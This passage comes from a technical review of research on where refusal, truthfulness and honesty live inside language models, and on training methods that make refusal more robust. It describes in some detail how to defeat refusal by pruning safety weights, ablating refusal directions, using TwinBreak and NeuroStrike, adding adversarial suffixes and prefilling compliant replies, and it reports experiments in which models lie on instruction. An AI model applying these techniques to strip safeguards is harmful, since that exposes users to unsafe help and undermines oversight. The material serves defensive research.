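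Removing the lowest-scoring 20% made almost no difference, so few of those weights can have been essential to refusal. The methods in the last two columns remove the same number of weights, but the fixed pattern did more harm in every case, so the damage depends on which weights are removed as well as how many. The fixed pattern forces the algorithm to delete some higher-scoring weights whenever three or four of them fall in the same group.

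### Lost safety weights or general damage

Pruning made the models refuse more harmless requests. With half the weights gone, the three models declined between 1.1% and 8.7% of ordinary instructions, compared with 0.4% to 2.5% when intact, and the rate rose for every model and method. If pruning had removed only the ability to refuse, the rate should have fallen. Instead, the models became worse at telling when to refuse, which looks more like general damage than the loss of a dedicated refusal mechanism. Some of the extra refusals may also be statements that the damaged model couldn't do a task.

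Cruder pruning had a similar effect, damaging refusal much less than other abilities. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two to seven whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They scored safety as the average of the rates at which a model refused unsafe prompts and helpfully answered harmless ones, so a model that treats both alike scores 0.5. The pruned models kept 29 to 64% of their original margin above 0.5, but at most 7% of their original score on school mathematics and at most 5% on calling software tools correctly.

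General damage doesn't explain everything. Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights of two Llama models with Wanda, once using refusals as the sample text for its scores and once using ordinary instructions. They also tried magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Accuracy in the table is the average of five standard benchmarks, and the cosine similarity compares each pruned model's refusal direction with the intact model's.

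| Model and method | Attack success, plain requests | With adversarial suffix | Accuracy | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, intact | 16% | 9% | | 1.00 |
| Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% | 59.5% | 0.35 |
| Wanda, ordinary text | 17% | 24% | 61.2% | 0.54 |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% | 53.6% | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, intact | 1% | 1% | | 1.00 |
| Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% | 61.4% | 0.73 |
| Wanda, ordinary text | 4% | 13% | 61.7% | 0.90 |

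Attacks with a suffix succeeded about half as often in Llama 2 and a third as often in Llama 3 when the weights to keep were chosen by their scores on refusals. These models were no better at other tasks, so their stronger refusals can't come from less general damage. Some weights that matter little for ordinary text must help the model refuse when it is under attack. The evidence is modest because each rate comes from only 100 requests and a test that looks for stock phrases, and the requests came from the same list as the refusals that guided the pruning.

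In *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), the choice of weights to prune also mattered at a fixed level of pruning. Models pruned with a version of SparseGPT modified to reduce social bias gave fewer unsafe replies on HarmBench than models pruned with the original, in all three model families tested.

In Chhabra and Khalili's results for both Llama models, pruning with refusals changed the refusal direction more than pruning with ordinary text but preserved refusal better. This contradicts their explanation that changes in the direction cause the loss of safety. The low similarities are also hard to interpret, because the recipe selects the most effective layer and token position separately for each model. In pruned Llama 2, the position always changed and the layer sometimes did too. The clearest comparison is Llama 3 pruned with ordinary text, where both stayed the same and the similarity was 0.90.

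In every compressed model they tested, removing the newly computed direction still increased compliance, so the method of refusing had survived even where its location had shifted. They could also strengthen refusal without restoring the lost weights. They changed the matrices that write to the residual stream in one layer to

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

where r is the original model's refusal direction before scaling to length one. This multiplies whatever the matrices write along r by 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Attack success with a suffix fell by 41% in Llama 2 pruned with ordinary text, and benchmark accuracy hardly changed. The change may simply make the model refuse more in general. In Llama 2 pruned with refusals, it cut compliance with plain requests by 41%, which would put the rate below the intact model's, and multiple-choice benchmarks wouldn't detect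 extra refusals of harmless requests.

A restoration experiment could measure how much of the lost refusal comes from removing safety weights. Researchers would find the refusal mask in the intact model, prune the model for compression, and then put back only the removed weights that belong to the mask. For comparison, they would put back the same number of other removed weights, matched in size and layer. If putting back the mask's weights restored refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones, and putting back the matched weights did not, pruning would have broken a safety subnetwork. If both sets helped equally, general damage would be the better explanation.

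## Whether honesty and truthfulness components survive further training

Researchers have also looked for the components behind honest and truthful answers, but they use these words for several different things. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

| What the model represents as the answer | What it says | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes |
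| Sydney | Sydney | no | yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | no | no |
| no particular city | Sydney | no | no |
| no particular city | "I don't know" | makes no claim | yes |

A model that represents the answer as Canberra but says Sydney is lying. The other two wrong answers are hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact without any instruction or incentive to lie. The reply is "Sydney" in all three cases, so wrong answers alone don't show whether a model is lying or hallucinating. In the last row, the model admits that it doesn't know, and a model can stop doing this even if its knowledge is intact.

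### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six chat models of 4 to 70 billion parameters for neurons that predict hallucination. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong without replying that it didn't know. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each reply that contained the answer.

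At each token, a neuron's score is the size of its contribution relative to the output of its whole feed-forward layer:

c_j = |a_j| · ‖w_j‖ / ‖f‖

Here a_j is the neuron's activation, w_j is the column of W_down that carries it to the output, and f is the layer's output. Gao and colleagues averaged these scores over the answer words, and separately over the rest of the reply. They then trained a sparse probe, a linear classifier that minimises

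L = prediction loss + λ · (sum over neurons of |θ_j|)

where θ_j is the weight the classifier gives to neuron j. The second term sets most of these weights to exactly zero. Only the answer words of wrong replies counted as positive examples, which discourages the probe from choosing neurons that are active in any factual answer or any text. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons.

H-neurons make up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the feed-forward neurons in each model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 9 of them and Mistral 7B about 160. On new trivia questions, probes on these neurons classified 70 to 84% of answers correctly, compared with 56 to 68% for probes on equally many random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, accuracy was 72 to 97% in five models but only 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, worse than with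 random neurons.

Questions that a model always gets wrong tend to be about obscure things, so some H-neurons may respond to unfamiliar names without causing errors. To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured over-compliance, their term for accepting a false premise, believing false text in the prompt, abandoning a right answer when the user doubts it, and complying with jailbreaks. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model.

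The results of the four tests tie the neurons more to compliance, including compliance with harmful requests, than to hallucination. The tests don't measure the rate of ordinary factual errors, although Gao and colleagues used such errors to find the neurons. Gao and colleagues also don't describe a control in which they scaled random neurons.

### H-neurons before chat training

Gao and colleagues tested whether chat training creates these neurons by applying each chat model's probe, unchanged, to the corresponding base model. The probes separated right from wrong answers better than chance in all six models and on all three question sets. In the two Mistral models, the AUC on trivia questions was above 0.86.

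They also measured how much the direction of each neuron's weights changed between the base and chat models, and ranked the neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). Randomly chosen neurons would average 0.5. The H-neurons averaged 0.97 in Mistral Small and at least 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so chat training had changed them less than most neurons.

The probe result is good evidence that the same neurons carry some of the same information before and after chat training. It doesn't show that these neurons are the best predictors in the base model, because Gao and colleagues didn't repeat the search there. They also compared the transferred probes with guessing, which is a weak baseline because random neurons had beaten guessing in the chat models.

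The small weight changes may also reflect how the probe selects neurons. The probe penalises large values of θ_j. Unless the scores are first rescaled, a neuron with larger scores needs a smaller θ_j, so it incurs a smaller penalty and is more likely to be selected. Other things being equal, neurons with larger output weights have larger scores. An update of a given size also changes the direction of a long weight vector less than that of a short one. The search may therefore favour neurons that would appear stable regardless of their function. Comparing H-neurons with other neurons of similar weight and activity would test this.

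### Six subjects and two kinds of question

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained probes of this kind in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faults in computer code. The probes' average AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

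The format of the questions may matter more than the subject. Only the general-knowledge questions ask for a free answer. The finance task is to label the sentiment of a sentence, and the moral and code tasks each offer two labels. In such tasks, if the model is wrong more often when it chooses one particular label, a probe can do well just by detecting which label it chose. If the model is wrong more often with the other label in the next task, the same probe will do worse than chance. Vaddi and Vaddi found probes that did worse than chance. In one model, the probe from the code task had an AUC of 0.210 on moral questions, which they attribute to neurons that signal errors in one subject and correct answers in another. The best transfer between subjects was between law and science, which are both multiple choice, with AUCs of about 0.7.

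A second replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), supports the format explanation. It used only open questions, and its probe for general trivia in Gemma 3 4B had a higher AUC on biomedical questions (0.868) than on trivia (0.811). A change of subject alone therefore doesn't necessarily make a probe fail.

### Representatives of larger groups

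Even when a probe works well, the neurons in it may be somewhat arbitrary. Suppose two neurons, A and B, always have the same score, and the best prediction needs a total weight of 1 on that score. The probe could use any of these combinations:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

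All three make the same predictions and have the same penalty on absolute weights, so a slight advantage for A in one sample can make the probe keep A and drop B, and another sample can reverse the choice. A penalty on squared weights would keep both neurons.

Cavus and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma 3 4B. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When they penalized squared weights instead and took the same number of top neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained. Repeating the search on resampled questions gave average Jaccard overlaps of 0.45 to 0.69. They conclude that the selected neurons represent larger correlated groups. They don't report how often a randomly chosen neuron is this strongly correlated with another, which would show whether H-neurons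 are unusual in this respect.

Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar overlap, 0.47 on average, when they repeated their neuron selections on the same models with five random search seeds. Two lists of equal size with that overlap share about 64% of their neurons, far more than expected by chance.

Both replications also repeated the causal test, this time counting wrong answers. Vaddi and Vaddi found that switching H-neurons off changed the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and tripling their activations changed it even less. Cavus and colleagues did find a significant effect, but it was the opposite of what would be expected if the neurons caused hallucination. Switching them off in Gemma lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the loss was specific to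 the H-neurons. The neurons help predict errors, but there is little evidence that they cause them.

Cavus and colleagues also provide a small test of component stability by comparing Gemma with MedGemma, a version with further medical training. Gemma's 9 neurons for trivia and MedGemma's 7 for biomedical questions had 3 in common, an overlap of 0.23. Because both the model and the questions differ, this overlap doesn't isolate the effect of the medical training. Changing only the questions, within Gemma, gave an overlap of 0.29, so most of the turnover could come from the questions. With so few neurons, though, a single match makes a large difference.

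### Truthful heads in a model's descendants

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads and a different kind of truthfulness, which is whether an answer agrees with the text or image in the prompt. An answer that accepts false text in the prompt can be truthful by this measure, but it counts as a failure in the H-neuron experiments.

They gave each model a context, a question and either a right or a hallucinated answer, and recorded the output of every head at the last token of the answer. They trained one linear probe per head to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The head's Truth Score is the probe's average accuracy on held-out examples. They then calculated the correlation between the scores of heads with the same position in two models:

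| Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Base text models and their vision-language descendants, same dataset | 0.77–0.98 |
| Vicuna 7B and its LLaVA descendants, different datasets | 0.51–0.64 |
| Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B | 0.04–0.08 |

The middle row is the more demanding test, because models tested on the same examples also share some of the noise in their scores. It still lacks a baseline, which would be the correlation between Vicuna's own scores on two datasets. If that correlation were only 0.6, the training that turned Vicuna into LLaVA would have changed almost nothing.

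The low correlation with Mistral is a weaker control than it looks because Mistral comes from a separate pretraining run. The correlation could be near zero even if Mistral had equally truthful heads in other positions. Choi and colleagues found that fitting a rotation between the two models' probes raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.31.

More seriously, the scores may not measure individual heads. Each layer's output matrix combines the outputs of its heads before the result enters the residual stream. The appendix describes taking the activations after this matrix and cutting them into as many slices as the layer has heads. If that is accurate, every slice contains contributions from every head. Fine-tuning could leave truthfulness in the same coordinates of the residual stream even if it changed which heads write to them.

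Choi and colleagues argue that truthful heads survive because they sit in layers that fine-tuning barely changes. In LLaVA-1.5, 16 of the top 20 truthful heads were in layers 10 to 31, but those layers contain 69% of all heads, so a random selection would put about 14 there. A simpler explanation is that attention head weights changed little throughout the model family, by an average of about 0.03 between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants.

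As a practical test, they used a base model's scores to strengthen the higher-scoring heads in its descendants. Accuracy at saying whether an object appears in a photograph rose from 87.7% to 88.3% in LLaVA-NeXT and fell from 86.9% to 86.7% in LLaVA-1.5. Random scaling lowered accuracy to 87.1% and 86.1%, respectively. However, the random scaling multiplied heads by factors from 0 to 2, while the score-based scaling used only 1 to 1.2 or 1.3. Shuffling the real scores among the heads would have been a fairer control.

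The evidence is harder to interpret for text-only descendants. Scaling with scores from Llama 2 7B raised Vicuna's accuracy at judging whether an answer was hallucinated from 38.9% to 48.5%, and scaling with scores from its own base model raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's from 34.9% to 37.4%. Both remained below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Vicuna also identified 68.8% of the positive cases, up from 9.4%, so the scaling may mainly have changed which verdict it tended to give.

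The evidence is firmer for a truthfulness direction, which is computed like the refusal direction but from true and false statements. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du and colleagues found that this direction was very similar in base and chat models, and that the base model's direction could change the chat model's true-or-false judgements. They also copied internal states between runs on true and false statements to map the layers and word positions where factual knowledge affected the answer. The maps for the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 or more. This is evidence that the function is stable, but the maps don't identify which heads or neurons perform it.

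### Knowing and saying "I don't know"

Fine-tuning on a narrow task often makes a model answer questions that it should decline. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that the model still recognizes these questions but has stopped admitting ignorance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Probes trained on the original model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one, without retraining. This is stronger evidence than the harmfulness probes of Tian and colleagues, which were retrained, because the information must have stayed in roughly the same directions. But the unanswerable questions contained false premises, so the probes may detect odd questions rather than the limits of the model's knowledge.

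To restore the lost behaviour, Shi and colleagues return selected weights to their values before fine-tuning. A "neuron" here is a row of a weight matrix. Its importance s for a task is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, and its priority is

r = s_honesty · log(s_honesty / s_task)

A row ranks high if it matters for admitting ignorance but less for the new task. The method selects the top half of the rows in each matrix, then restores them only in the 40% of matrices where fine-tuning changed them most, which amounts to 20% of the weights. A final step, called compensation, adjusts the restored rows to fit the weights that keep their new values.

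The most informative measure is the refusal gap, which is the share of unanswerable questions the model declines minus the share of answerable questions it declines. The table shows the gap in percentage points, averaged over five tests, after fine-tuning on HotpotQA or on medical exam questions (MedMCQA).

| Rows restored | Compensation | HotpotQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 31.1 | 34.6 |
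| Random | no | 23.0 | 35.1 |
| Selected | no | 33.1 | 41.8 |
| Random | yes | 36.3 | 40.4 |
| Selected | yes | 42.6 | 46.2 |

Restoring the selected rows beat restoring random rows by 6 to 10 points in every comparison, so the selection does find weights that matter. After training on HotpotQA, however, restoring the selected rows without compensation widened the gap by only 2 points, less than restoring random rows with compensation did.

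Shi and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. These improved more, but F1 can be high even when a model refuses indiscriminately. For example, one rival method scored 67 on a test where its refusal gap was only 1.4 points.

The results suggest that the model still recognised internally when it didn't know something, but that fine-tuning changed the weights that turn this signal into an admission of ignorance and so impaired its ability to say so. A fifth of the model is far from a sparse subnetwork. The search also deliberately favours weights that fine-tuning had moved, so it can't be used to determine whether the original honesty components were stable.

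### Twelve heads for lying on request

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, come closest to testing honesty in the strict sense. They chose questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct nearly always answered correctly, then told it to lie. A wrong answer under that instruction contradicts something the model evidently knows. They define

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(correct answer)
P(lying) = 1 − P(correct answer, when told to lie)

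For the questions in this experiment, the probability of hallucination was below 0.1 and the probability of lying was above 0.9.

They used a greedy search to find the heads responsible for lying. They switched off each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn and selected the one whose removal reduced lying most, then looked for the best head to remove along with the first, and so on. With 12 heads off, lying fell to the level of hallucination, so the model answered about as accurately as if nobody had asked it to lie. With 20 heads off, the model also gave an accurate description of Jeff Bezos when asked for a made-up one.

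These heads may pass on the instruction to lie rather than produce the lie itself. Huan and colleagues found that lying depended on attention to words such as "lie" and "deceive" in the prompt, and a model that can't attend to those words will just answer the question. Ablating the same heads while instructing the model to do something else, such as answer in French, would show whether they are specific to lying. Steering the model towards honesty lowered its accuracy on general knowledge from 61.3% to about 59.5%, but Huan and colleagues don't report a general knowledge test for the head ablation.

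Single-head ablations also picked out a few influential heads in Qwen2.5 7B, so both models show sparsity. Huan and colleagues didn't repeat the search on a further-trained version of either model, so the stability of lying heads remains untested. A greedy search can settle on one of several workable sets, as the searches for circuits in GPT-2 did.

### Old lists and new searches

The findings of Gao and colleagues and Herring and colleagues do not establish that honesty components survive training better than refusal components, because the two studies used different tests. Gao and colleagues identified H-neurons in a chat model and found that the same neurons still predict errors in its base model. Herring and colleagues identified the most responsive refusal neurons separately in base and chat models and found little overlap.

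Refusal and honesty look more alike when researchers apply the same test to both. When Wu and colleagues tested refusal neurons from parent models in their descendants, those neurons still mattered, as H-neurons did in base models. When Cavus and colleagues identified H-neurons separately in Gemma and MedGemma, most of the neurons differed, as Herring and colleagues found for refusal. A list from one model can remain useful in a related model even if a new search would select other neurons from the same correlated groups.

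The truthfulness direction is similar in base and chat models, but the refusal direction changes considerably between them. This may be because predicting ordinary text already rewards a model for distinguishing true statements from false ones, while refusal depends more on later training.

None of these studies compares honesty components across training seeds. Vicuna and Mistral differ in data, developer and training recipe as well as seed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the seed. The models that Chang and colleagues released would allow a better test, as they would for refusal.

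Quantization has had more attention, but only at the level of behaviour and internal signals. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked compressed models to judge statements as true or false, a test of truthfulness. Most 4-bit versions stayed close to the original. The exceptions depended on the rounding method as well as the number of bits:

| Model and statements | Original | One version | Another version with the same number of bits |
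|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, two claims joined by "and" | 91.8% | 73.7% (AWQ, 4 bits) | 93.4% (GPTQ, 4 bits) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, negated claims | 93.2% | 49.4% (AQLM-PV 2x8, 2 bits) | 92.0% (AQLM-PV 1x16, 2 bits) |

Fu and colleagues also found that quantized models often gave false answers when prompted to lie, although their internal activations still separated true statements from false ones. Obeying such a prompt is a sign of damage only if the original model obeys it less often. The activations show that the information survived, but different neurons or heads may now carry it. To find out, researchers could repeat the searches for H-neurons, truthful heads and lying heads on a 4-bit model and compare the results with repeated searches of the original.

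## Training methods that confine, restore or spread safety

Several training methods are based on the idea of a safety subnetwork. Some confine safety training to a few neurons, some restore safety weights after fine-tuning has changed them, and some force a model to refuse without the components it used before. Each method rests on an assumption about stability but can work even if that assumption is false, so a lower attack success rate doesn't confirm the assumption.

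### Confining training to safety neurons

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, strengthen refusal by training only neurons that respond to harmful requests. A "neuron" in their method is one output of W_gate or W_up, the first two matrices of a feed-forward layer. The method has five steps:

1. Run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record each neuron's highest activation in each prompt.
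2. Train a linear probe on each matrix to separate the two kinds of prompt. Keep the neurons whose probe weight is positive and more than three standard deviations above the matrix's average.
3. Group neurons that respond to similar prompts.
4. Freeze everything else and train one update per group, using harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.
5. Add each group's update to the incoming weights of all its neurons.

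The published parameter counts suggest that the search selects about 700 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and 1,600 in Qwen2.5 7B, or 0.15 to 0.3% of the candidates. The researchers trained ten text models of 1 to 15 billion parameters on plain requests, then tested them on 1,000 jailbreak prompts. The table gives average attack success according to two judge models.

| Training | Weights trained | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard |
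|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| All weights | 7,617 million | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LoRA | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Circuit Breaker | 29.3 million | 27.1% | 14.1% |
| SN-Tune | 115.8 million | 50.4% | 11.2% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |

NeST beats LoRA by 6.5 points with one judge and 0.5 with the other. The LoRA baseline was rank 1, the smallest possible, to keep the number of trained weights similar. SN-Tune also trains only safety neurons, but by the first judge's scores it made the models less safe. Selecting safety neurons is therefore not enough on its own to improve safety.

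After NeST, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on school mathematics, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. The models refused only 0.9% of harmless prompts, but the prompts came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless training examples. This rate doesn't show how the models treat harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The selection of neurons looks stable. Probes trained with different random seeds selected sets with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.77, and probes trained on two different harmful datasets reached 0.90. Chance would give less than 0.002. Surprisingly, changing the data altered the selection less than changing the seed. The dataset comparison kept the harmless prompts fixed, and probably the seed as well, which would make the two probes more alike. A fairer test would change the seed and both sets of prompts together.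 Probes find neurons that carry information about harm, but in Llama 2, carrying that information was a poor guide to which attention heads refusal depends on.

Behrouzi and colleagues also used their lists to repair ten public models that other developers had fine-tuned from the original ten for purposes such as medicine, finance and Korean. Attack success averaged 53.8% in these descendants. The researchers reused the neurons and groups from each parent, trained new updates on the descendant, and reduced the average to 0.8%.

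Reusing the list assumes that the neurons keep their role, but the repair could succeed even if they don't, because each update changes their incoming weights and can give them a new role. Repairing the descendants through random neurons would show whether the old list works better than a random one. In a similar experiment in *SafeEvo*, training random rows produced most of the reduction in attack success.

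The descendants also came from the original models, not from models trained with NeST, so the experiment doesn't test whether NeST's improvements survive fine-tuning.

### Putting safety weights back

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, repair a fine-tuned model without training it again. They copy weights from a reference model, which they make by exaggerating the effect of preference training. If W₀ is the LoRA update after supervised fine-tuning and W_a is the update after preference training, the reference model uses

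W_e = W_a + β(W_a − W₀)

with β = 0.9. A weight that preference training moved from 0.10 to 0.14 becomes 0.176.

They then reduce the reference model's LoRA matrices to the directions that matter most for safe replies, and mark the largest 20% of the entries as safety neurons. They compare the marked entries in the reference and fine-tuned models, layer by layer. The more a layer's entries differ, the more likely the method is to replace them with the reference model's.

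The main test used Llama 3 8B, which received safety training and was then fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Most of the examples were film reviews to label as positive or negative, and 5% were harmful. The table compares ways of choosing which entries to replace.

| Entries replaced | Unsafe replies | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| Random | 46.1% | 95.8% |
| Highest Wanda scores | 31.4% | 95.8% |
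| Highest SNIP scores | 30.1% | 96.0% |
| NLSR's selection | 20.4% | 96.2% |

SafeLoRA, an earlier method that corrects whole layers, left 52.1% of replies unsafe. NLSR also lowered the share of unsafe replies from 53.1% to 18.4% in Mistral 7B, but only from 56.3% to 36.4% in Qwen2 7B.

The random control, which *Q-resafe* lacked for its mask, shows that the selection matters. Li and colleagues found poor agreement between NLSR's regions, but they trained new LoRA matrices for every dataset, so the two results are compatible. The repair needs only one region, found once, whose entries correspond in the reference and fine-tuned models. They should correspond if fine-tuning continues from the aligned model's LoRA matrices, as it appears to.

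Much of the benefit also comes from adding safety that the model never had. When Yi and colleagues copied entries from the ordinary aligned model, unsafe replies fell from 55.7% to 44.4% after fine-tuning on news topics, and from 53.2% to 41.5% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Copying the exaggerated entries lowered them to 29.9% and 25.1%. Restoring what fine-tuning had damaged thus accounts for less than half of the improvement in this comparison. (The main results, apparently with the same settings, are about ten points lower still, at 19.7% and 15.4%.)

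The gain from random entries may have little to do with safety weights either. In the published formula, the repair multiplies the marked entries of the reference model's LoRA matrices, B and A, does the same with the unmarked entries of the fine-tuned model's matrices, and adds the two results. This leaves out every product of a marked and an unmarked entry. If a random 20% of each matrix's entries are marked, 4% of the terms (0.2²) come from the reference model, 64% (0.8²) stay the same, and the other 32% are dropped. Dropping that much of an update could weaken what the model learned from the harmful examples, whichever entries the method marked.

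Yi and colleagues also report that safety neurons found for one fine-tuning task can repair a model fine-tuned on another. But the marked entries come from the reference model, which is the same for every task, so only the choice of layers can differ between tasks. Yi and colleagues don't report how often repaired models refuse harmless requests. This gap is serious because the reference model refuses nearly every harmful request and may refuse many harmless ones.

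### Removing safety neurons so that others take over

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, switch off safety neurons during training instead of protecting them, so that the rest of the model learns to refuse. They find the neurons with TwinBreak, an attack that compares activations on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The attack switches off the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activations differ most, then repeats this four more times.

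They then fine-tune the model with DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe replies and 1,000 harmless examples. They switch off the highest-scoring safety neurons at the start, then switch off more at intervals until all the selected neurons are off. After training, they switch them back on with their original weights.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran TwinBreak again on the trained models to search for a new sparse subset, then removed whatever it found. They also tried NeuroStrike, which finds neurons with probes, and refusal-direction ablation. The scores run from 0 for no harmful help to 1 for specific and convincing help, and each cell gives the score before and after training.

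| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Some scores fell by 90% or more, but NeuroStrike kept about half of its effect in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Running TwinBreak for 15 rounds, which removed about 15% of the neurons, raised its scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

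In controls on Gemma, DPO without switching off any neurons lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, and DPO with random neurons switched off lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, and switching them off gradually gave 0.23. Extra preference training therefore explains about 40% of the improvement, and most of the rest depends on which neurons were switched off. This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse through other components, though it comes from one model and one attack.

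A low score could also mean that the model is damaged and writes nonsense. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they don't measure how widely safety has spread. They also don't report how many neurons both the old and new searches found, which would show directly whether other neurons had taken over.

The side effects were small. The trained models refused 1 to 4 of 100 harmless requests with alarming words, about as many as before, but training had included 150 requests from the same list. MMLU scores changed by −3.2 to +0.7 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with popular wrong answers, rose by 9 to 14 points. Dashtbani and Dmitrienke describe this as greater honesty and truthfulness, but the test measures only truthfulness. They don't report TruthfulQA scores for DPO alone, so the preference training may have caused the rise.

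The models also resisted ordinary jailbreaks better. Across ten kinds of reworded request, average attack success fell from 42–69% to 13–33%. For Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breaker did slightly better on this test (16% versus 18%) but gave almost no protection from NeuroStrike, with a score of 0.79. Another defence, Deep Refusal, resisted all these attacks but refused 48% of the harmless requests.

### Training more than one refusal direction

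Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to directions in the residual stream. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. They then remove it and all the earlier ones while training the model to refuse harmful requests. On harmless requests, they remove nothing and keep the model's predictions close to the original's.

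Removing several directions one after another doesn't work unless they are perpendicular. Take x = (1, 1), r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Removing r₁ from x leaves (0, 1). Removing r₂ from that leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which extends along r₁ again. Coalson and Hong therefore replace the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space, put these in the columns of a matrix Q, and compute

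x′ = x − QQᵀx

Coalson and Hong tested five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of jailbreak. Average attack success fell from 28.4% to 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. The best of these, latent adversarial training, trains a model to withstand harmful changes to its activations. Its 2.1% isn't significantly different from 1.6%, but the method made the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models answered 61% of these after latent adversarial training, compared with 80% after Coalson and Hong's training and 92% originally. Average accuracy on general tasks hardly changed, from 63.4% to 62.9%.

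Several directions from earlier training rounds still worked in the final models, but ten rounds did not produce ten working directions. Adding any one of five directions to Llama 3 8B's activations cut its compliance with harmless requests below 80%, and three of them cut it below 10%. Six directions cut compliance below 80% in Gemma 2 2B, and four did so in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama, the first five directions were active on harmful prompts, while the last five were almost inactive.

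Removing all ten directions from Llama raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. The same test raised it to 97% in a version whose training had removed only the latest direction in each round. This comparison is strong evidence that removing the directions together during training made the model independent of them. Something outside the ten directions can therefore produce refusals, and Coalson and Hong suspect a non-linear mechanism.

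Coalson and Hong then searched four of the trained models for new refusal directions. Removing a direction computed from average activations gave attack success of at most 1.5%. Removing one found by gradient descent was no more effective in three models, but attack success reached 17% in Llama 3 8B. However, a defence called CAT also held up well on these tests, though it has no step for creating extra directions and only trains against adversarial changes to the input vectors. Attack success averaged 5.5% against CAT and 2.5% against Coalson and Hong's method. Surviving the removal of one new direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has several refusal directions.

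The researchers got a more informative result by searching again for safety weights, using Wanda and the set difference from Wei and colleagues. In three of the four original models, removing the selected weights raised attack success to at least 85% with an accuracy loss of less than 8%. The trained models lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success first passed 85%. The stock-phrase test may have made the trained models look less robust than they were by counting gibberish as successful attacks. Training to make refusal less dependent on particular directions seems to have made it less dependent on particular weights too, even though the training did not target individual weights.

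Even after training, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 84 to 88% of the time when the researchers started its reply with 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. The model's various ways of refusing may all act mainly at the start of a reply. The other models held up better, and average attack success across all five fell from 49.6% to 21.7%.

### Switching off attention heads at random

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, spread refusal across attention heads without choosing in advance which heads to remove. When training on 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals, they switch off each head with a probability of one half and double the output of the rest to keep the average total output the same. They leave all heads on for harmless examples.

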